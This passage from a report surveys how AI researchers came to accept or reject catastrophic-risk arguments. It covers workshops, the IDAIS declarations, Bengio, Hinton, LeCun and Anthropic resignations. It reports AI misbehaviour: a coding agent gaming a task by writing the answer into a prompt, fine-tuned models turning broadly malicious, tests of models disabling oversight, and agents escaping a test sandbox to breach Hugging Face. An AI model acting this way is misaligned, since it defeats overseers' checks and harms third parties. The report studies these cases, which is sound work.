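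The programmes mostly follow the technical approach. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk in which Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind asked theorists to study topics that practitioners care about and to make testable predictions. At the latest workshop, held in Seoul in July alongside ICML, speakers repeatedly discussed reliability and measurement. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton pointed out that aviation and nuclear engineers never certify a system on a single accuracy score. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI wanted developers to state safety properties in advance and test them, and complained that benchmarks measure how well a model codes but not how often it will delete a company's database.

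In another Seoul talk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had analysed the off-switch game ten years earlier, described asking a coding agent to improve a prompt for a toy planning problem. The agent got a perfect score by writing the answer into the prompt. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports his explanation that training rewards goals a computer can score at the expense of the goals people care about. He added that he and the safety field had been slow to take this seriously. An engineer who has used a coding agent can follow the example without knowing any of the theory, and may have had a similar experience.

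Nobody has published what participants did after these workshops. The testimonials on FAR.AI's website come from people who needed little persuading, such as Yoshua Bengio and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. A newcomer's account is more useful. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim writes that the talks in London gave a quick survey of the field, but that the main value came from two days of one-to-one conversations with people who had thought about the problems for longer. If that is typical, the workshops do much of what Arkose did by telephone, but for people who have already decided to come.

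IDAIS has the most senior participants of any of these channels. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started it in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. The scientists have since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting to the Cold War conferences of scientists that followed a 1955 appeal by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

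The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Participants spent the three days drafting and signing a joint statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement warned that people with very little capacity of their own would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. It asked governments and developers to set, in a legal agreement, the levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release.

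The statement mentions loss of control, the central risk in most AI safety arguments, only near the end, as one of the broader dangers ahead. The group includes Bengio and Russell, so it clearly hadn't forgotten this risk. The scientists may have put misuse first because it was more urgent, or because governments that distrust each other can still agree about terrorists. The order suits an audience like Hobbhahn's academics, who found deliberate harm easier to believe in than a machine with the wrong goals.

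The statement also appeals to the interests of people who want AI to succeed. The full text, published by Tsinghua University in Chinese and English, gives the example of the Chernobyl disaster, which devastated the nuclear industry and still hurts it, although modern reactors are much safer. A serious AI catastrophe could destroy public trust in the same way. A research head who thinks extinction is absurd could accept this argument and support the same precautions.

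These meetings show that leading scientists in China and the West can agree on a text, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the founders were already concerned and the other participants chose to come. Singapore has started a second series of this kind, with exchanges in April 2025 and May 2026. The May 2026 exchange led to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It sets out research problems, so scientists can support it without agreeing about how likely a catastrophe is.

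Agreement among scientists may matter less than it seems if governments don't act on it. According to an article Tsinghua University published in September 2026, experts at IDAIS and similar meetings have already discussed many of the technical questions about AI misuse. The article concludes that the main obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China is now political.

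## First-person accounts: senior researchers who changed their minds and those who did not

In January 2016, Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines were greatly overestimating the field's progress. By the time he helped start the IDAIS meetings in 2023, he was worried about catastrophic risk. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He and Hinton later became the most prominent researchers to change their minds about the danger, while LeCun, who knows the same arguments, still rejects them.

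All three are technical leaders, and few others have explained themselves at such length.

### Bengio's explanation

Bengio had known the arguments for years before he accepted them. In October 2019 he joined a public Facebook debate in which Stuart Russell and LeCun argued over whether a coffee-fetching robot would resist being switched off.

Bengio describes his resistance in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to laboratory staff published on 8 October. He writes that he played down his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe so he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that the risks, if real, were remote and that others would find a solution in time. Gates heard both reassurances from conference authors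 in 2022.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio realised that the field was much closer than he had assumed to very capable systems that nobody knows how to control. In blog posts in 2023, he wrote that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought five to twenty years more likely. This change in his forecast made an old argument urgent, and he does not describe meeting a new one.

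The letter appeared almost four years after the event, so the memory may be tidier than the experience was. But Bengio gave a similar explanation in August 2023, when he wrote that researchers find the danger hard to accept because it makes them question the value of their own work. He put it more mildly in a November 2026 interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, saying that, like most people, he had focused on the good side of his work and should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier. These accounts are similar enough to show that he didn't invent the explanation recently.

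Bengio's account could still be wrong, because people often misjudge what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. Bengio may have been biased in 2016, or he may have made a sensible judgement about a field whose best programs could label photographs and had only just learned to play Go well. He can't easily tell which, now that he knows what came next.

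His views have kept changing. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic because of research at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, which is trying to build a model that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions. By November he expected things to go wrong sooner than he had before the summer, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The two views are compatible, since a solution could exist without there being enough time to use it. He told CBS News that current training is like rewarding drivers for arriving quickly while putting speed detectors along the road, so that they learn where the detectors are and slow down only there.

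Of the people who have described changing their minds, Bengio is the clearest example of someone who acted on it. He stopped researching how to make AI more capable, and he has shortened LawZero's research plans because he thinks time is running out.

### Hinton and the advantage of copies

Hinton had also heard the warnings long before he acted on them. He told The New Yorker in 2015 that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When the interviewer asked why he carried on, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So he was already worried about AI in 2015, and the main change in 2023 was in his view of how soon machines might surpass people.

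For decades Geoffrey Hinton had assumed that artificial neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. When he left Google in the spring of 2023, he said he now thought digital networks might already learn better than brains do. He pointed out that the largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet contained far more knowledge than any one person.

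His explanation was that digital systems can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in weights, which are numbers that set the strength of its connections. Engineers can run many copies with identical weights and give each copy different material to read. Each copy works out how its weights should change to reduce its errors, and the engineers average these changes and apply the result to every copy:

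*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Here *w* is the weights, *gᵢ* is the direction in which copy *i*'s error would grow fastest, *n* is the number of copies, and *η* sets the step size. After the update, every copy has learned something from the data each of the *n* copies processed. Laboratories already train large models in roughly this way.

People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another because no two brains are wired alike. They have to explain things to each other, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits of information. Copies of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights can exchange 16 trillion bits in one update, as many as in 160 billion sentences. Most of those bits are probably redundant, but if only one in a million were useful, the exchange would still match 160,000 sentences, more than several long novels contain.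 Hinton told the BBC to imagine 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it".

This argument is about ability and does not explain why a capable system would harm anyone. Hinton relied on instrumental convergence to explain that. A sceptic could therefore accept everything he said about copies and still dispute his conclusion. The sharing also happens mainly during training. Copies of a chatbot in public use normally run with fixed weights, so what one learns from a customer doesn't reach the others until the company trains the model again.

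Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works in Paris, rejects the argument completely. In an October interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he summarised it as the belief that scientists have worked out how the brain works, can rebuild it in silicon, and can then copy it until the copies' combined learning produces superintelligence. He said none of these steps was credible.

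Jordan's summary is unfair to the 2023 version of Hinton's argument, since Hinton had come to think that digital networks might be better than brains because they work differently. Copying networks and averaging their updates are also routine. Hinton gave a strong reason to expect machines to know more than people, but a weaker one to expect their intelligence to grow explosively, and Jordan has good reason to doubt that last step. If the errors in the copies' updates are random and independent, averaging *n* updates reduces the noise only by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred copies reduce it tenfold. Copies trained on the same internet data will also learn much the same things.

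### Sceptics who know the arguments

LeCun was a postdoc in Hinton's laboratory, and Bengio was a postdoc with Jordan, who also supervised the doctorate of Andrew Ng, another well-known sceptic. They share so much background that it is hard to attribute their disagreement to differences in technical training.

A French article on LeCun's dispute with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, sets out his main reasons:

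- The wish to dominate comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence.
- Language models don't really understand the world.
- Engineers can build guardrails into a system from the start.
- Alarm about AI helps large companies obtain rules that keep out competitors.

LeCun's point about guardrails answers the argument from instrumental convergence, but his point about evolution does not, because that argument doesn't depend on evolved drives. In the 2019 debate he said that a designer would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that people would see small failures and correct them before large ones happened. He was rejecting the assumption, in examples like the off-switch calculation, that the agent cares about nothing except its task.

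LeCun has not changed his mind since. He told Fortune in late September that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents (reported in Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In his view, the agents did what people had asked them to do and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

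If he is right about the sandboxes, his own reassurance looks weaker. It depends on competent people building the guardrails, and he thinks some of the richest companies in the field failed at a fairly ordinary example of that work. He could reply that the failures were survivable and that the companies will now do better, as engineers usually do after an accident. Bengio fears that with a more capable system, they might not get another chance.

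LeCun also has a commercial interest. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is pursuing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so he benefits if people think those models are a dead end. This interest is no better a reason to dismiss his views than Amodei's shares are to dismiss Amodei's.

Jordan also blames the incidents on bad engineering. He told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. But he and LeCun explain the executives' warnings differently. LeCun calls Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere, and says that telling people AI could kill them is the worst marketing imaginable. Jordan thinks the warnings are theatre, and expects companies that have gone public to excuse missed targets by saying they were busy saving humanity.

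Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made a more deliberate effort than most sceptics to hear the other side. In 2015 he compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he asked worried researchers to explain how AI could cause extinction, and recorded a conversation with Hinton. The two agreed that some consensus among AI scientists on the risks would help. But Ng still found the scenarios vague. He said many of them amounted to the claim that extinction could happen, which nobody can disprove. He thought AI was more likely to help people survive dangers such as pandemics and climate change.

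Ng then tested GPT-4 himself by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, telling it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminding it that people cause them. He reported in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that he couldn't get it to use the command. The test has the same weakness as Thorstad's question about tumours.

In January 2026, months before the summer's incidents, he was still trying to lower expectations and proposed a stricter test for AGI. A judge would give a system several days of ordinary computer work, and the system would have to do it as well as a skilled person.

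Field suggested that scepticism may come mostly from not knowing the safety literature. That cannot explain the scepticism of LeCun, who has publicly debated instrumental convergence with one of its best-known defenders, or of Ng, who sought out the arguments and remained unconvinced. But they are only two people, and most conference authors have never spent an hour discussing the question with Hinton.

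### Two departures from Anthropic

People who already accept the arguments still disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked for several technical leaders but was not one himself, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

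In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said that no single discovery had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. His examples were AI's recent results in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face. He also said that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that the whole thing could well go wrong. In this report's terms, he agreed with the argument before he felt much concern.

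He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to cut corners in its oversight.

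Coxon resigned because of what he expected competition to do to Anthropic, a company he thought was trying to act responsibly, so his resignation is not evidence of misconduct there. His public statement that neither company was acting responsibly is consistent with this, because he regards joining the race as irresponsible in itself.

Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Axios reports that Coxon left after four. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Jordan suspects that people who resign in this way enjoy the attention and only pretend to give up money, because they already have their stock options, but he is wrong about Coxon's Anthropic shares. Giving them up cost Coxon far more than signing an open letter would have, which is good evidence that he meant what he said.

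Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on 11 September, about two weeks after he left the team. He had already planned to write about his decision, and Coxon's resignation made him do it sooner. His next job was at METR, which assesses AI risks independently. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He thinks that even keeping progress at its present speed could be a win, but doubts that governments will act while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing.

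Benton already worked on making AI safe, so he did not need to be persuaded that it was dangerous. He says he changed his mind about where he could do the most good.

On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, publicly agreed with him but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport explains why he found such replies more shocking than the resignation.

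A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105). Hubinger called the 10% figure a personal view and gave no calculation. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger means it and was working on these problems long before anyone made money from language models. This is evidence that Hubinger is sincere, but not that the number is right, because someone who chose this career almost a decade ago probably already thought the risk was high.

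Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, said that concern generally rises with seniority. Hobbhahn found the reverse in academia, where professors and postdocs were the most dismissive. Both could be right about the people they know. People worried about AI safety founded Anthropic, so its most senior staff were likely to be worried from the start.

### The reasons for staying

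Bengio grants that there are good reasons to stay at a frontier laboratory, even in the letter that asks people to leave. He first mentions that staff have access to far more information and resources than the public. Studying how the most capable models misbehave requires access to those models, and companies often keep them private for months.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, makes the fullest case for influence. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. He said such a company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. He also thinks a responsible company can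 push its rivals to behave better by attracting good staff.

Karnofsky also argues that the race would go on without the people who worry about it. He says too many companies don't believe in the risks or don't care, and would be delighted to see Anthropic drop out. He therefore rejects the usual picture in which every company would like to slow down but feels that it can't. He expects progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns left the field. Coxon attributed a similar belief to his former colleagues. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but think they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly.

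This argument is strongest for an ordinary engineer whom a company can replace in a month, and much weaker for technical leaders, who are hard to replace and whose departure would be news. Even if the race would continue anyway, taking part improves the outcome only if Anthropic's safety research does more good than the competition it adds does harm, and nobody has measured either.

Karnofsky also has a large financial stake in the answer because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The belief that others would build it anyway may be true, but it also allows people to keep interesting, well-paid jobs, much as the belief that others would fix the problem once allowed Bengio to continue his research. Bengio's appeal also deserves some suspicion because it is partly a recruitment letter. He tells readers that groups like LawZero need people like them, and that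 Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

Resignation, more than strategy, may explain why many staff stay. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course was very risky. He told TIME that they stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Benton describes the same feeling among safety researchers he knows, who believe their companies are trapped. In an interview broadcast by The Public's Radio, a person named Liu put the chance of doom at around 50% and was smiling "because there's nothing we can do about it".

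These people know the arguments, agree with them and are concerned, yet they carry on as before. More persuasion about the risk would not change what they do. They would need a reason to think that acting could help.

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by laboratory staff in favour of being able to slow AI down, suggest that the mood is common. A copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. One signatory, Swante Scholz of Google, worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown. Coxon and Hubinger both signed, but six weeks later one left Anthropic and the other stayed, so their signatures were a poor guide to what they would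 do.

The list also gives the fatalists a reason to reconsider. Each predicts that the others will keep racing, but over a thousand of those others have asked for a way to stop. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, commented that coordination becomes possible once everyone knows that everyone else wants to slow down. Karnofsky could answer that 1,116 of the signatures came from four American companies, and that he was mostly worried about people who would never sign.

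### Stories that reach the public

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after his resignation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The size of the audience is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, and a reader who first heard the warning in September might wrongly think that insiders had only just become afraid.

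An audience also affects what people say. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private, while Jordan thinks they exaggerate for attention. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly in public under their own names while still working at Anthropic, which makes it harder to believe that the fear is only an act or that staff there have to hide it.

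Some departures attract attention but reveal little about the researcher's reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, which could describe a dispute over safety or a difficulty common to almost any job.

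Journalists also have little reason to interview someone who heard the arguments in 2016, thought about them again in 2023 and remained unconvinced, unless that person is as famous as LeCun. People who have quietly become less worried are even harder to find. Published accounts can show the reasons people give for changing their minds, but counting them would not show how many researchers have done so, or in which direction.

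Hindsight is harder to correct for, and Coxon noticed it in himself. When TIME asked whether he regretted his work, he said "definitely", then added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. If language models had stopped improving in 2023, Bengio might now remember ChatGPT as a brief scare, and LeCun's confidence would look like foresight. Bengio and LeCun could make their future accounts more reliable by writing down now what they would expect to see by 2028 if they were wrong. If Bengio had written such a note in 2016, readers could now tell whether ChatGPT met a standard he had already set or led him to adopt a new one.

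## The behaviour of AI systems: demonstrations, incidents and the response of 2026

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 wanted to see misalignment in current systems before they would consider working on it. The sceptical forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 also said that a real demonstration would affect them far more than another argument. Since then researchers have produced misaligned behaviour in the laboratory many times, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. No survey followed the same technical leaders through these events, so the evidence of persuasion is mostly their statements and their companies' actions.

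### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, reported that teaching a model to write bad code made it malicious in general. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

The discovery was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers were studying how well models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, which was accurate. It also rated its own alignment at 40, which the researchers found strange enough to investigate. When they asked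 it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, wished for AI to enslave humans, or recommended murder as the solution to an unhappy marriage.

After the extra training, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer number is the 5.9% rate on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, to which GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Even at that rate, someone who asks 20 such questions has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.941²⁰) of getting at least one misaligned answer, if each answer is an independent draw.

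The experiment is convincing mainly because of its comparisons. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but had an educational purpose. So faulty code alone did not cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was quietly giving people something harmful.

This result bears on Thorstad's objection that a language model has learned a great deal about what people value. The fine-tuned model had clearly learned what people regard as evil, since it produced many different examples of it, but that knowledge did not make it behave well. The result does not illustrate instrumental convergence, however. The model wasn't pursuing a plan, and it could answer the same question kindly on one attempt and viciously on the next.

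Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). All of this advice made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features people can often interpret. Strengthening one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. They could also suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code with just 200 examples of good behaviour.

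Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Perhaps a model learns from human writing what a villain is like, and the bad code then leads it to act like one. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the explanation as unsettled and notes that the measured rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

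Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, each trained twice. The effect held in GPT-4o but appeared consistently in only two of the open models. It also appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

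This is less reassuring for frontier laboratories than it sounds, because the two models that consistently went wrong were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models studied, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series.

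Outside researchers reacted differently to the original finding. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that it was "clear evidence of a huge problem". He also said it confirmed an intuition already spreading among alignment researchers, so it may have strengthened a view he was inclined to hold. Sara Hooker, a technical leader who then ran a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, found it potentially dangerous that anyone who trains a released model further can undo its alignment. But she called the findings illuminating and expected researchers to find better methods. The many follow-up papers show that the result changed what people worked on, but they may not reflect concern, because a strange finding that other teams can easily repeat would attract researchers anyway.

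### Contrived tests and ordinary use

Even if the figures above are accurate, they may not apply to commercial chatbots, which are not trained on 6,000 examples of sabotage. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026). He thought the risk was low for people who use standard commercial models and higher for organisations that fine-tune their own. Some of OpenAI's results support him. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was slightly misaligned to begin with or had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, but they became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

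*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a wider complaint about tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its designers don't want. It compares these tests to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

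In one of the AI tests that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable its oversight. A model that does so may be scheming or just following the instruction. Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions, fewer anecdotes and less talk of what models "want", and say they do so because they take the risk seriously.

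By their standards, the insecure-code experiment is fairly good. It had control conditions, its results were counts of answers rather than anecdotes, and nobody told the model to be evil. Choosing the eight most striking questions afterwards was the kind of selection they warn about, but the larger set of questions corrects for it.

Several of the original researchers have also answered the charge that the training was unrealistic. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) admit that their set-up is small and artificial. But they argue that any real training set will contain some bad examples among a much larger number of good ones, so they tested mixtures. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for an answer laid out like computer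 code.

The researchers got a similar result with a model trained on a mixture of data in which only the fish recipes were poisonous. The model behaved perfectly when they said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. Further training didn't reliably fix the problem, since models trained on insecure code could still misbehave in coding contexts after 10,000 examples of good behaviour. OpenAI's quick repair may therefore have partly hidden the fault instead of removing it.

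This is a good reply to anyone who trusts a clean test result. It doesn't show that any product on sale has such a fault, and a sceptic could still ask for a case in which nobody planted the bad examples.

### From July to September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI noticed the breach on 19 July and told the public two days later (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). By 29 July it had disclosed that the agents had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). Anthropic also disclosed incidents, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as similar but less severe. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report calling the Hugging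 Face breach a "warning shot".

The breach is better evidence than the laboratory demonstrations in one way, because nobody had trained the agents to be malicious or told them to attack Hugging Face. But it happened while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, rather than during ordinary use. Analysts quoted in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) blamed the company for not fully isolating the test, much as Yann LeCun did later.

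Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "an unprecedented event". He asked OpenAI to give independent researchers the agents' full records and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. A person could make both requests without believing that AI might permanently escape human control.

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the OpenAI incident had behaved like a fanatical group, attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task.

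He conceded that the breach had hurt no one and done little economic damage, but he feared the same behaviour in a more capable system. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents might take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that models' abilities will grow faster than their behaviour improves. If he is right, there may not be time for engineers to learn from small accidents, as LeCun hopes they will.

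Among the heads of frontier laboratories, Amodei has given the clearest account of how the behaviour of AI systems changed his position. He had been writing about accidents in AI since "Concrete Problems" in 2016 and had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he already knew of the danger. The incident helped to change what he thought companies should do about it.

He also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of the day, in his view, could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Supporters of the 2023 letter could answer that governments might have used the time to set up the outside inspections he now wants. Experiments on current models might also teach researchers less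 than he hopes, if much more capable systems differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, since the other two depend on other people.

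Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that this had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the essay probably did not persuade him. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). His reply gives little evidence of whether the essay persuaded him, though he has been warning about AI since 2014. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

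Before these statements, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a shared body to set safety standards, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση*, a Greek article that draws on the Washington Post. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July.

### The opposition and its reasons

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, telling reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who put him on speakerphone. Mint's *Trump doubles down on AI push, speaks to Nvidia CEO* quotes Trump as saying that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He argued that the critics were helping China and that data centres make states wealthy, though he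 allowed that people should act "prudently". He also wrote that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

The point about China is an argument against slowing down, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems could escape control. In these statements, Trump gave no technical reason to think they couldn't.

Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, both technical founders, argued that companies can deal with the danger themselves, though neither called it a hoax. Huang called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice". His advice was to "Run as fast as you can", but to stop and get it right if a product seems out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. He saw no need for new laws. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he repeated that individual companies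 are responsible for safe use at a meeting on AI that the King opened in Scotland on 17 September. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), published on 2 October, reports that he also pressed Amodei about his warnings at the White House.

Zuckerberg thinks customers will insist on safety. He said "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities", and that a company whose models do harm faces serious liability. The argument makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because a harmed customer can leave or sue. It is weaker for what happened in July, because the agents were in an internal test and had no customers who could stop buying them. Liability still applies, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about the difference between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one many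 times larger.

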